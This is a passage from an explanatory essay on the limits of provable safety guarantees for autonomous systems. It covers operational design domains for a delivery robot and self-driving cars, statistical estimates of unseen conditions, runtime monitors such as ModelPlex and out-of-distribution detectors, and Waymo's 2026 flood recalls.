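### From the laws of physics to a world model

The most ambitious way around these problems is to build the world model from the basic laws of physics and prove that its simplifications are sound. A simplification is sound if it doesn't exclude anything the underlying physics allows, even if it leaves out detail. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that today's best physical theories are "completely accurate in certain domains", and that effects these theories don't cover, such as quantum gravity, appear irrelevant to current AI systems. They expect the main obstacle to be the immense amount of computation this approach would need.

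But a model built on accurate laws can still be inaccurate. Newton's laws held on the steep street where the stopping formula failed. The coefficient of friction summarizes the complicated contact between rubber and road, and is not a basic law.

Critics of the approach argued in 2024 that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to prove, say, that a new virus is harmless. Even with such rules, they added, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough. Mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree. They write that a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that have to be observed.

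Defenders reply that a model has to be correct but doesn't have to be exact. If a model's only claim about a temperature is that it stays below 50 degrees, the model is correct whether the true figure is 20 or 49, and a proof that needs only this limit still works. A limit can also hold for a range of starting conditions, whereas an exact forecast needs exact ones. The robot's proof already relies on such a limit for friction.

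This is a good answer to the demand for complete rules and complete measurements, but somebody still has to show that the limit is true, and the limit has to be narrow enough to be useful. If the delivery company wanted to cover every road surface, including wet ice with a friction coefficient of 0.05, the robot could drive at no more than 4.7 m/s (17 km/h) all year, which is slow but might be acceptable. For a new molecule, the equivalent might be a prediction that its effect lies somewhere between harmless and fatal, which is correct but doesn't help anyone decide whether to make it.

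The critics seem right about toxicity and disease for now, and the defenders about braking distances. Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by proving a narrower claim. For example, they would need a model of the human body to prove that a DNA synthesis machine never makes anything harmful, but only a model of the machine to prove that it never makes a sequence on a fixed list of known pathogens. The narrower proof doesn't cover a dangerous virus that isn't on the list.

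## Conditions that nobody put on the list

An ODD is also a list, with the same weakness as the list of pathogens. Engineers can exclude frost or steep streets only if they think of them, and a proof doesn't protect against whatever they forgot. So it matters whether a list of attributes can ever be complete and, if not, how much is probably missing.

### How long the list gets

NHTSA's 2017 guidance listed road type, geography, speed and weather as things an ODD should cover, followed by "other domain constraints". On a variety of vehicle projects, Koopman and Fratrik, in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (2019), found that the "other" items could be numerous, and hard to list without a lot of experience. They sort ODD factors into eight kinds:

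| Kind of factor | Examples |
|---|---|
| Terrain | slope, banking, friction, roughness |
| Environment and weather | icing, glare, visibility, electromagnetic interference |
| Infrastructure | lane markings, traffic lights, lanes that change direction by time of day |
| Rules and expectations | traffic law, social norms, how drivers signal to each other |
| Regional differences | blue stop signs, horizontal traffic lights |
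| Communications | bandwidth, delay, reliability |
| Freshness of map data | roadworks, temporary traffic rules |
| Expected frequencies | which rare things, such as toll booths, are still in scope |

Some of these, such as social norms, have no obvious place among ISO's branches of scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements.

The ODD is one of four lists in the paper. The others cover objects and events, the vehicle's own manoeuvres, and faults. Their entries include street festivals, endangered species, chairs put out to save a parking space, and smashed insects on a sensor. Koopman and Fratrik still call the result "almost certainly incomplete". They mainly want to keep teams from overlooking things other engineers already know about.

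In *Defining the operating environment*, a guide from the University of York, Hawkins finds it reassuring that the published taxonomies overlap so much, but notes that their developers would not claim they are complete. The overlap may be weaker evidence of completeness than it seems. NHTSA's researchers based their taxonomy on a review of over 50 sources, and a group at the University of Waterloo based another on a review of standards and research papers. An omission in the older literature could easily have ended up in both.

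### Wrong ranges, missed combinations and missing attributes

The easiest mistake to find is a wrong range for a known attribute. If the delivery company had set its friction limit at 0.35, the ODD would have included roads where the robot needs 27 m to stop. A few braking tests at the limit would reveal the mistake.

Koopman and Fratrik warn that some combinations of conditions are dangerous even when engineers have dealt with each condition separately. The robot might cope with a wet road and with a low sun, for example, but lose sight of obstacles when the sun reflects off the wet road. Thirty attributes form 4,060 groups of three, so nobody will test them all. Even unlikely combinations matter, because one that occurs once in a million trips will occur about every 50 days in a fleet of 1,000 robots that each make 20 trips a day.

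A missing attribute is a different kind of problem, because there is no variable to test. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that this particularly affects machine learning because ODDs are written around what people find hard about driving, such as fog and rain, while a neural network may have trouble with something else. In one of their examples, an image classifier labels street art on a building as a bus. They propose probing the network to find the conditions in which it works, though they are unsure how feasible this is.

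Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, illustrate the difference with a universe of two planets. If astronomers model the lumpy planets as points, their predictions will be slightly off, but measuring the lumps will improve them. If there is a third planet that nobody knows about, better measurements of the first two will not fix the model. Gansch and Adee, who work at the car supplier Bosch, conclude that engineers can never completely rule out this second kind of ignorance on open roads. They think watching vehicles in service is a better remedy than building in redundancy, since engineers can only build in what they know.

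### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually known by its number, ISO 21448, deals with vehicles that behave dangerously although nothing has broken. The sensors or software may not be good enough for the situation, or the specification may have left something out. The standard does not cover component faults, which have their own standard, or cyberattacks. It divides scenarios into four areas, which for the delivery robot might look like this:

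| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a dry, level street | Area 2: frost |
| Unknown | Area 4: a brass band, which nobody considered but which makes no difference | Area 3: mirrored shopfronts, before anyone thinks of them |

Developers can deal with a known hazard by improving the system, restricting where it operates or handing control to someone else, and can then test the result. They can't do this for a scenario that nobody has thought of. For Area 3, the standard therefore has them estimate the remaining risk, compare it with an acceptance criterion, and continue the work once the vehicles are on the road. Gansch and Adee describe the aim of the standard's 2019 forerunner as a "sufficient reduction" of unknown unsafe scenarios, which doesn't require a complete list of them.

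The standard also helps developers move scenarios from unknown to known. According to *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023), the standard provides a list of scenario factors as a starting point and recommends exploratory analysis where developers poorly understand how the system interacts with its surroundings. The paper's own method starts from perception errors, so it can find a new condition only after errors have happened. If more errors remain unexplained than chance would produce, the method adds a new condition to the model.

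### Exploding manholes

Czarnecki (2026) points out in *Systematizing the Unusual* that ISO 21448 gives examples of outside hazards but no systematic way to find them, and proposes a five-step method called GOBI.

The first is an inventory of everything on and around the road, from trailers to utility poles, in much more detail than the ODD standards provide. In the second, analysts combine each item with "guidewords" for ways things can be abnormal, such as "unsecured", "malfunctioning", "illegal" and "exploding". They discard the many combinations that make no sense. "Exploding" and "manhole" do make sense together, though the pairing sounds odd, because New York's fire department sent crews to nearly 4,000 manhole explosions between 2009 and 2018, or about one a day.

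The third step is to analyse the causes, effects and likelihood of each hazard and decide how a vehicle should respond. For example, smouldering cable insulation or leaking gas can fill a manhole with flammable fumes. If these ignite, the explosion can throw the cover tens of metres into the air. Smoke sometimes comes out of the vents for minutes beforehand, so a vehicle could learn to keep its distance from a smoking manhole.

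Analysts then search for public recordings of the hazard, from dashcams, phones or doorbell cameras, and check that they are genuine. They annotate each recording and add anything new to the inventory and the list of hazards. In one video from Burlington, Ontario, a truck's tyre bursts and the truck veers into oncoming traffic. The annotation lists 11 hazardous conditions that occur within four seconds, including flying vehicle parts and a cloud of dust.

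The catalogue now has 347 hazardous conditions, with 893 videos and 344 images. Only about 100 of the conditions came from the first systematic pass through the guidewords, even though Czarnecki used GPT-4 and GPT-5 to suggest candidates. The other 250 or so came from looking at recordings. This is probably the best evidence that people can't write a complete list at a desk. The exact proportion is less informative, since some later entries may be finer versions of earlier ones.

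GOBI can't show how many conditions are still missing, and Czarnecki says the catalogue remains incomplete. The number of recordings is also a poor guide to how common a hazard is, because people are much more likely to film someone riding on the roof of a car than an earthquake while crossing a bridge. Because most of the hazards come from scenes with human drivers, the catalogue probably includes few hazards that cause problems only for machines, such as mirrored shopfronts.

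### Estimating what remains unseen

Statisticians have a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. I. J. Good and Alan Turing used it in code-breaking during the Second World War, and ecologists use related methods to estimate how many species they have yet to find. If n encounters include f₁ types that appear exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is

probability that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ f₁ / n

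Suppose the robot's company sorts 10,000 logged encounters into types, and 120 types appear exactly once. If the company removes one encounter from the log at random, there is a 120 in 10,000 chance, or 1.2%, that its type doesn't appear among the other 9,999. The next real encounter is in much the same position as the removed one, so about 1.2% of future encounters will be of a type that isn't in the log. For a robot that has 200 encounters a day, that is two or three a day.

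*Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes, 2025) quotes a proof that the mean squared error of this estimate is at most 1/n for n encounters, however common or rare the types are. For 10,000 encounters, the typical error is at most one percentage point, which is large compared with an estimate of 1.2%. Another bound in the paper brings the error below half a percentage point if there are at most 500 types in total, but the company doesn't know how many types there are.

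The number of unseen types is harder to estimate than their share of encounters. Chatterjee and colleagues note that the classical formula for predicting how many new types a further sample will contain becomes unstable when that sample is as large as the first. For fragile data, *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) proposes a correction that moves the estimated number of unseen types towards half of the maximum possible, so with poor enough data the estimate depends mostly on that maximum.

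Neither estimate says anything about danger. Most of the 1.2% may be brass bands.

### Why roads are a hard case

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, that encounters are independent, and that people agree on what counts as a type, but none of these assumptions is quite true on roads.

If the company collects its log between June and August, the 1.2% applies to similar days, and autumn may bring far more new conditions. Moving to another city or country may do the same. Czarnecki notes that people riding on top of a van are fairly common in parts of South-East Asia and Africa but very unusual in North America.

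Encounters are also rarely independent. When a water main bursts, every robot in the district may drive past it. If two robots log the same burst, the type no longer appears exactly once, and it drops out of f₁. If this happened to half of the 120 types, the estimate would fall to about 0.6%, though the chance of meeting a new type would not have changed. The company can reduce this error by counting each event once, but it then has to decide which encounters belong to the same event.

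Agreeing on what counts as a type is probably the worst problem. The estimate can range from zero, if everything is "traffic", to 100%, if every encounter is its own type. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) studied this in *Blind-Spot Mass* with wristbands and other worn sensors that recognise activities. In one dataset, 14 activities became 78 types once they also distinguished the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement. With still finer distinctions, about 95% of the activity fell into types with fewer than five examples. Even that figure leaves out types that never appeared, because they calculated it from observed frequencies, which give those types a probability of zero.

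Pal and colleagues remark that few people have connected such estimates to the risks of deploying machine learning. The closest work on driving uses a related calculation, the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many packets someone must buy to complete a set of picture cards. If a type of scenario has probability p, the chance of missing it in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.0001, this falls to 1% after about 46,000 encounters. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, used simulation for a motorway with 45 known types and concluded that 50,000 recorded scenarios would give 99% confidence that no type with a probability of 0.0001 or more was missing. For types ten times rarer, the same confidence would require over 500,000 scenarios.

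Three of their four sets of frequencies, including this one, were invented. They also warn that more data from the flatlands is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. The result also applies to only one missing type at a time. Suppose there are a thousand types with a probability of 0.00001 each. After 50,000 encounters, about 600 of them would still be missing, and together they would make up 0.6% of future encounters. The 99% statement would not account for this total, but the Good–Turing estimate would, because about 300 of the other types would have appeared exactly once.

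In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) applied the coupon calculation to traffic filmed by drone on German motorways. A neural network sorted three-second scenes into categories. To be 95% confident of having seen every category with a probability of at least 0.001, they needed 3,853 scenes when using 64 categories and 35,773 when using 253. Their training set of 9,841 scenes was therefore complete with 64 categories but far from complete with 253, and they had no reliable way to choose between the two schemes.

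They had also balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane were about equally common, which does not match their frequencies on the road. Each scene contained only the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles, so an oil spill could appear in the data only if it changed how the cars moved.

A report of full coverage can therefore mean very little. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) reached 100% under certain conditions, with over 200,000 scenarios from the same drone recordings, but only for aspects that the researchers had already chosen. They left the completeness of the data to future work. In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe uses "completeness" to mean how well a dataset covers the declared scenarios, so a dataset could pass even if the declaration itself was incomplete.

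### Forbidding everything else

One reply is to forbid whatever the ODD doesn't list. The restrictive rule already does this formally, but the robot has to follow it while operating on the street. If 1.2% of encounters are of unlisted types, a robot with 200 encounters a day would meet something forbidden on about ten days in eleven. The company could check each new type and add it to the list, and the robot would gradually stop less often.

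That assumes the robot detects the unfamiliar condition. Statistical detectors can flag some unfamiliar inputs, but diesel on dark tarmac may look like any other wet patch. The robot would then be outside its ODD without anyone knowing. The ban would not protect the pedestrian in that case, though it keeps the proof technically correct and may shield the company from blame.

A blanket ban also excludes conditions without giving the reasons that would make excluding them credible. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) holds that developers need either an arguably complete classification of scenarios or a reason for leaving any out. Koopman and Fratrik likewise want engineers to handle a combination of factors properly or rigorously justify treating it as improbable.

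Forbidding conditions works much better where someone controls the site. In a fenced depot, the owner can keep out horses, cyclists and mirrored glass, and the list of remaining conditions may be nearly complete. Gansch and Adee count restricting the ODD as a way to prevent uncertainty, and they generally favor trying prevention first, but a company that wants to deliver parcels in a city can't keep these things off the streets.

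### Effects instead of causes

A better reply is to define the domain by effects. The robot's ODD already does this in one entry, since "friction of at least 0.5" excludes ice, diesel and wet leaves without naming them. Koopman and Fratrik's list mixes causes, such as icing, with effects, such as friction and visibility.

For its top speed of 12 m/s, the company could write the whole domain this way:

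- the sensors detect any stationary obstacle in the robot's path at least 25 m ahead
- the brakes act within 0.5 s
- the robot then slows by at least 4.9 m/s every second

If all three conditions are true, the robot stops within 20.7 m, whatever the weather. Mirrored shopfronts violate the first condition, an overloaded processor violates the second, and frost and the steep street each violate the third. The company can check that the list is complete, because the proof uses no other facts about the street or the machine. A list of causes cannot be checked this way. This seems to answer the problem of missing attributes, at least for one specification at a time.

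Taken to the extreme, however, this approach defines the domain as "wherever the stopping distance is shorter than the sensor range". The guarantee is then that the robot stops in time wherever it can stop in time, which is true but almost empty. The company still has to do the hard part, which is to show which streets meet the condition on which days, and for that it has to go back to rain, oil and leaves.

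The effects of a condition can also be hard to measure. The robot can measure its deceleration by braking hard, but only for the stretch of road it has just covered. Detection range is harder to measure, because an obstacle that the sensors miss does not appear in the data until the robot reaches it. For example, a robot that mistook a bus for street art would report that its sensors were working well, whereas the opposite mistake would only make it stop unnecessarily.

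Finally, the list is complete only for the harm in the specification. Czarnecki mentions robotaxis that kept driving over downed power lines and a fire hose in use. A robot with a perfect stopping distance could do either if nobody had specified that its sensors should treat such things as obstacles. The company would still have to ask which kinds of harm it had forgotten, but there are probably far fewer kinds of harm than things that can happen on a road.

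In practice the company needs both descriptions. The proof can use effects as its premises, and the dispatcher can use causes, such as the forecast and the map, to judge whether those premises will hold today. Because the premises are effects, a street made slippery by the first wet leaves is outside the ODD even if nobody listed leaves. The robot may still drive down it at 12 m/s unless something on board can detect the loss of grip.

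## Detecting that the system has left its domain

The delivery robot needs a runtime monitor to notice the loss of grip on wet leaves. A runtime monitor is a component that checks during operation whether the assumptions behind a guarantee still hold. It can compare sensor readings with the limits in the ODD, test whether camera images resemble the training data, or check whether the world model's predictions match what happens.

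### Checking the declared attributes

The most direct monitor checks live readings against the ODD. The robot can measure its speed and position, the time and the rain, and a short program can compare each value with the permitted range. Because the rules are simple and known in advance, engineers can verify the monitor itself.

Friction is harder to check. If the robot has no sensor for it, the company has to check something it can measure instead, such as whether the air temperature is above 3 °C. That rule would catch most frost, but not spilled diesel on a warm, dry street.

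Such a check can also give a graded answer. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes one for a car that parks itself. It starts from the hazard of hitting a pedestrian whom the car fails to detect, and traces the causes back to measurable conditions such as fog, light and the angle of the sun. Each condition is divided into numerical bands, so that the densest fog, for example, means visibility under 60 m. Live readings go into a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of linked events depend on one another. The network estimates how likely the car's object detector is to work correctly, and how uncertain that estimate is. Near the edge of an ODD this is more informative than true or false, but someone still has to decide how low the estimate may fall before the car stops.

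### Inputs unlike the training data

Neural networks tend to do worse on inputs that differ from their training data, even when the conditions satisfy every rule in the ODD. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector learns what the training data look like and flags new inputs that differ too much from them. The leverage test for new chemicals does much the same for a simple linear model.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested such a detector alongside other monitors in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. The monitored network finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The ODD required clear daylight, no fog or rain, one fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside a defined approach cone. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways.

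Their ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against the approach cone. It could not check the weather, because the dataset did not record it. The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, randomness and number of edges, and rejected the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training set. They also built a monitor that looks for signs of error inside the network by comparing the values in the last layer with those from correct detections during training.

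The network made an error on about 20 of every 100 test images. The monitors had these effects, per 100 images:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Inside the network | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues call them complementary because they mostly caught different ones. But the monitors also rejected 41% of all images. They caught 9.7 errors per 100 images, while rejecting as many images at random would have caught about 8.2. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images the monitors accepted. Only the monitor inside the network did clearly better than chance by itself, catching about twice as many errors as random rejection would have.

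This comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to reject conditions that the network wasn't designed for, even if the network gets the answer right. The OOD method was also deliberately simple. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

They then degraded the test images with fog, blur, noise and excess brightness. The ODD monitor could detect none of this, including the fog that the ODD explicitly excluded, because the recorded position and angles stayed the same. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images and the OOD monitor rejected every one. But it also rejected almost every image with the lightest noise, where the network still got 68% right. With a medium "frosted" blur, however, the network was wrong on 39% of images, and the OOD monitor caught fewer than one in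 six of those errors.

### Checking predictions with ModelPlex

A world model also makes predictions, which a monitor can compare with what happens. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such a monitor from a model that a theorem prover has already shown to be safe.

Their running example is a water tank that must not overflow. At least once every ε seconds, a controller measures the amount of water x and sets the net flow f into the tank. The tank holds at most m litres and can drain at up to 1 litre a second. The model lets the controller choose any flow that satisfies

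−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x) / ε

The upper limit is the flow that would fill the remaining space in ε seconds. The controller runs again within that time, so in the model the tank never overflows.

A monitor could simply check that x is at most m, but then the alarm would come after the overflow. ModelPlex instead checks whether the model can explain the change between two measurements. If the tank held x₀ at the last measurement and holds x₁ now, t seconds later, the monitor requires all of the following:

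- −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x₀) / ε
- x₁ = x₀ + f·t
- x₀ ≥ 0 and x₁ ≥ 0
- 0 ≤ t ≤ ε

Suppose a 10-litre tank contains 9 litres, ε is 2 seconds, and the controller may add up to 0.5 litres a second. If it adds the full amount, the model predicts 9.5 litres after one second. If the tank instead contains 9.8 litres, perhaps because a valve has jammed, the monitor trips while there is still room in the tank. In practice, the equation needs some slack for physical effects that the model leaves out.

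These conditions are easy to get wrong when written by hand. For instance, an engineer might mistakenly write t = 0 because the model resets its clock at the start of each cycle. ModelPlex derives the conditions in advance inside the theorem prover, so only arithmetic is needed during operation.

By the resulting theorem, if the earlier state met the proof's starting conditions and the formula is true of the two measured states, then some run of the model leads from the earlier state to the current one. The safety proof covers every run of the model, so the current state is safe too. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies the method to a driving model and says that the current state "inherits the safety proof".

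This check covers only the present, and the system may already be unsafe when the monitor trips. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add two more checks. A controller monitor compares each command with the choices the verified model allows, and replaces any forbidden command with one proved safe. A prediction monitor calculates whether any disturbance up to a stated size could make the system unsafe before the next check. It needs a limit on how far reality can deviate from the model, and they write that safety guarantees are impossible without one. They later extended the method to uncertain measurements in *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018).

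ModelPlex replaces the assumption that the model is accurate with the weaker assumption that the model's error stays below a stated limit between checks. This is an improvement, but the limit still has to come from measurements.

The method can also detect a departure from the domain only when it changes the system's behaviour. At a steady speed, the delivery robot moves the same way on frost as on dry tarmac. Its model predicts that full braking slows it at 4.9 m/s² or more. On frost with a friction coefficient of 0.3, full braking slows it at only 2.9 m/s², so the monitor would trip almost immediately, but by then the robot would already be braking for an obstacle it was going to hit. Gentle test braking wouldn't help much, because slowing at 2 m/s² only shows that the coefficient is at least 0.2. To confirm a coefficient of 0.5, the robot would have to brake as hard as that friction allows,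 which could endanger a cyclist behind it.

### How early the alarm has to come

Suppose the robot does have a friction sensor. If the monitor waits for a reading of 0.5, the alarm comes too late, because the robot needs time to react and friction may keep falling. The right trip level depends on four quantities:

- friction falls by at most r per second
- the monitor checks it every T seconds
- the fallback takes F seconds
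- the sensor is wrong by at most e

In the worst case, the sensor reads too high by e, and the reading is only just above the trip level, so no alarm sounds. Friction then falls at the maximum rate for T seconds until the next check, and for another F seconds while the robot carries out the fallback. It must still be at least 0.5 at the end. This gives

trip level = 0.5 + r·(T + F) + e

Say that friction falls by at most 0.05 per second, the monitor checks once a second, and the sensor error is at most 0.05. The fallback is to slow from 12 to 9 m/s, which takes 2 seconds. At 9 m/s the robot can stop within 25 m at any friction above about 0.2. The trip level is then

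0.5 + 0.05 × (1 + 2) + 0.05 = 0.70

Because of this margin, the robot must stay below its top speed on every road with a friction between 0.5 and 0.7, although its proof covers those roads. Since the sensor can also read too low, the alarm may sound at a true friction of up to 0.75. Checking ten times a second would lower the trip level only to about 0.66, because most of the remaining margin comes from the fallback time and the sensor error.

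The formula also depends heavily on the maximum rate of change. A limit of 0.05 per second may be reasonable for a road that is slowly getting wet, but not for the edge of a patch of ice. If friction drops from 0.8 to 0.3 within one metre, a robot at 12 m/s crosses that metre in a twelfth of a second, so the rate is 6 per second. The trip level becomes 18.55, which no road could meet.

To detect ice, the robot needs a sensor that measures friction ahead of it. Suppose the sensor has a range of 25 m and the robot has to stop before the ice. Stopping takes up to 20.7 m, so the robot can travel at most 4.3 m between when the ice comes into range and the next check. At 12 m/s, the robot must check about every 0.36 seconds.

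Developers often report a typical warning time, but the margin has to cover the worst case. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) built a monitor that predicts collisions from the messages between the parts of a simulated self-driving system. The median warning came 4.2 seconds before the collision in one setting and 2.8 seconds before it in another. The delivery robot needs up to three seconds between checking and slowing down, so at least half of the warnings in the second setting would come too late for it.

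### When most alarms are false

Exits should be rare if the company has chosen its ODD well, which makes alarms hard to interpret. Suppose the robot leaves its domain once every 1,000 hours, the monitor misses 10% of exits, and it also raises one false alarm every 50 hours. Over 10,000 hours:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Exits | 10 |
| Exits that trigger an alarm | 9 |
| Exits that go unnoticed | 1 |
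| False alarms | 200 |

Only 9 of the 209 alarms, about 4%, are real. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise no more than about one false alarm every 1,100 hours. The company could reduce false alarms by lowering the trip level, but the monitor would then miss more exits from the domain.

At a rate of one unnoticed exit per 10,000 hours, a fleet of 1,000 robots that each work ten hours a day would have one exit a day on average. Most of these exits would do no harm, since the robot usually doesn't need to brake hard.

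Some research monitors raise far more false alarms than this. Cheng and colleagues measured their results at a false positive rate of 5%, meaning the monitor flags one in twenty harmless moments as dangerous. At ten checks a second, that would be 1,800 false readings an hour, though many would merge into a single alarm.

The figure of 10% missed exits is also hard to establish. In 10,000 hours of testing there would be only about ten exits, and the company would need some other way to detect the ones the monitor missed. Even if the monitor caught all ten, the company could be 95% confident only that the miss rate was below 26%. Showing with the same confidence that it was below 10% would require the monitor to catch 29 exits in a row, which would take about 29,000 hours. Staged exits are quicker, but the company can stage only conditions it has thought of.

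### Shared blind spots

A second monitor reduces missed exits from the domain, but by less when a single cause can blind both monitors. If two monitors each miss 10% of exits independently, both miss only 1%. Suppose instead that each still misses 10% in total, but in 5% of exits a single cause, such as mud on a shared camera, blinds both. If their other misses are independent, both miss about 5.3% of exits, so the second monitor roughly halves the misses instead of cutting them to a tenth.

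Monitors can share data as well as sensors. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that needs 0.95 m to stop, including a safety margin, but has only 0.8 m of reliable clearance because something blocks its view. If its map is out of date, the planner may choose a route that looks clear, and a separate controller may approve the speed because it relies on the same map.

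*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for automated vehicles intended to reduce this dependence. Several different AI models detect objects, and a voting mechanism excludes any model whose output differs too much from the others. Another monitor checks for objects unlike those in the training data. If it finds one, the vehicle switches to a detector that uses no AI. This detector groups the points from a laser scanner and classifies each group by shape and size, labelling rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians.

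A detector with fixed rules does not share a neural network's gaps in training, but the two may share sensors. Mirrored shopfronts could mislead any detector that depends on laser measurements. The switch to the simpler detector also depends on the monitor for unfamiliar objects, so if the monitor misses one, the AI stays in control. Someone who feeds false readings to the sensors could defeat every check that relies on them.

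Cheng and colleagues instead look for the blind spots directly. They use their monitor's mistakes to choose which scenarios to simulate next, then retrain the monitor on the results. This worked better than choosing scenarios at random or searching only for collisions, but it can find only blind spots that the simulator can reproduce.

### What a novelty detector cannot learn

More training data would not fully solve the problem either. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022) proves that in general no method can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs from normal examples alone. In the theorem, a learner uses these examples to pick a detector from a fixed family. Learning succeeds if the detector's expected error approaches that of the best detector in the family as the number of examples grows, at a rate guaranteed for every possible combination of normal and unfamiliar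 inputs. This is impossible whenever two detectors in the family draw the line between normal and unfamiliar in different places.

The delivery robot illustrates why. Suppose its training images include tarmac that is dark and shiny with rain. If snow is the only unfamiliar condition the robot will meet, the best detector accepts dark, shiny patches. If the only unfamiliar condition is diesel, which looks the same as rain on tarmac and is more common in this district, the best detector rejects them. The training images are identical in both cases, so training produces the same detector, which is a bad choice in one case.

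Diesel and rain are indistinguishable here, but Fang and colleagues prove that learning can fail even if normal and unfamiliar inputs never look alike. Their proof assumes three things about the family of detectors the learner chooses from. For any given input, the family contains a detector that rejects it. There is no limit on how many different inputs a detector in the family can accept. And the family's VC dimension, a standard measure of how many patterns it can fit, is finite.

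Novelty detectors can still be useful despite these results. In the longer *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang and colleagues point out that some of the conditions may not hold in practice, and they describe practical cases where learning is possible. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the definition of learnability so that the number of examples needed may depend on which unfamiliar inputs turn up. Several of the impossible cases, though not all, then become possible. The theorems rule out a detector with a guarantee that covers every kind of unfamiliar input. If a company reports that its detector misses 10% of exits, the figure applies only to the kinds of exit the company tested.

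### Flooded roads in San Antonio and Atlanta

Detecting a dangerous condition is also not enough if the system then responds wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away and that nobody was hurt.

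Waymo's engineers must have anticipated flooding, because the software could already detect a "potentially untraversable" lane. The defect was in the response, since on faster roads a car might slow for such a lane without stopping.

Waymo restricted its operations the same day, and four days later its safety board decided on a recall of 3,791 vehicles. The interim remedy narrowed what the report calls the "approved scope of operation", with weather-related controls and map changes meant to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. Waymo was still working on a final remedy. In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA required the company to describe that remedy in an amended report.

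The interim remedy made Waymo rely more on predicting floods before its cars met them. On 20 May, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood advisory, according to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). An empty car got stuck before Waymo's other internal triggers could take effect, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. In terms of the margin formula, conditions changed faster than the warning system could respond. Within days, Waymo suspended service in six US cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

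An AJC videographer was in another Waymo that got stuck three times that day. She said it drove into one flooded road at normal speed and, under a bridge, chose the lane with more water. If her account is right, this looks more like a failure to recognise the water than the San Antonio problem did, though a passenger can't see what the software detected.

A car that fails to recognise water needs better sensors, training data or monitors, whereas a car that recognises water and drives in needs a different driving rule. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers Waymo's July recall over freeway construction zones, lists both failing to recognise a zone and wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards.

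Missed exits and incorrect responses both count towards the total risk. If the delivery robot's monitor catches 90% of exits and the robot then responds correctly 95% of the time, it handles 85.5% of exits properly. A company that measured only the monitor would overlook nearly a third of the failures.

Keeping cars away from likely floods can compensate for either weakness, but only when the company can predict the flood. AJC asked Waymo how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main, and the company did not answer.

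## What remains of a guarantee outside its domain

Suppose the delivery robot's monitor detects frost. The robot is now on a road that its proof doesn't cover, but it must still act. The safety guarantees it still has depend on how the engineers wrote the original guarantee and on whether they built a backup that needs fewer assumptions.

### When the condition is false

The robot's guarantee is a conditional, and in logic a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. Frost makes that part false, so the guarantee is compatible with both a crash and an ordinary delivery.

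The robot may still be safe outside its domain, where the guarantee doesn't apply, just as a street can be wet on a dry day because someone has washed a car. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that the robot is unsafe there, but it is probably more dangerous to treat a winter of uneventful deliveries as proof that the robot is safe in frost.

The guarantee also stops applying whether conditions fall slightly or far outside its domain. The robot still stops in time at a friction of 0.45, but the proof covers neither that road nor wet ice. Before the robot drives on that road, someone has to do a separate calculation to check that it can stop in time.

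### Guarantees that weaken gradually

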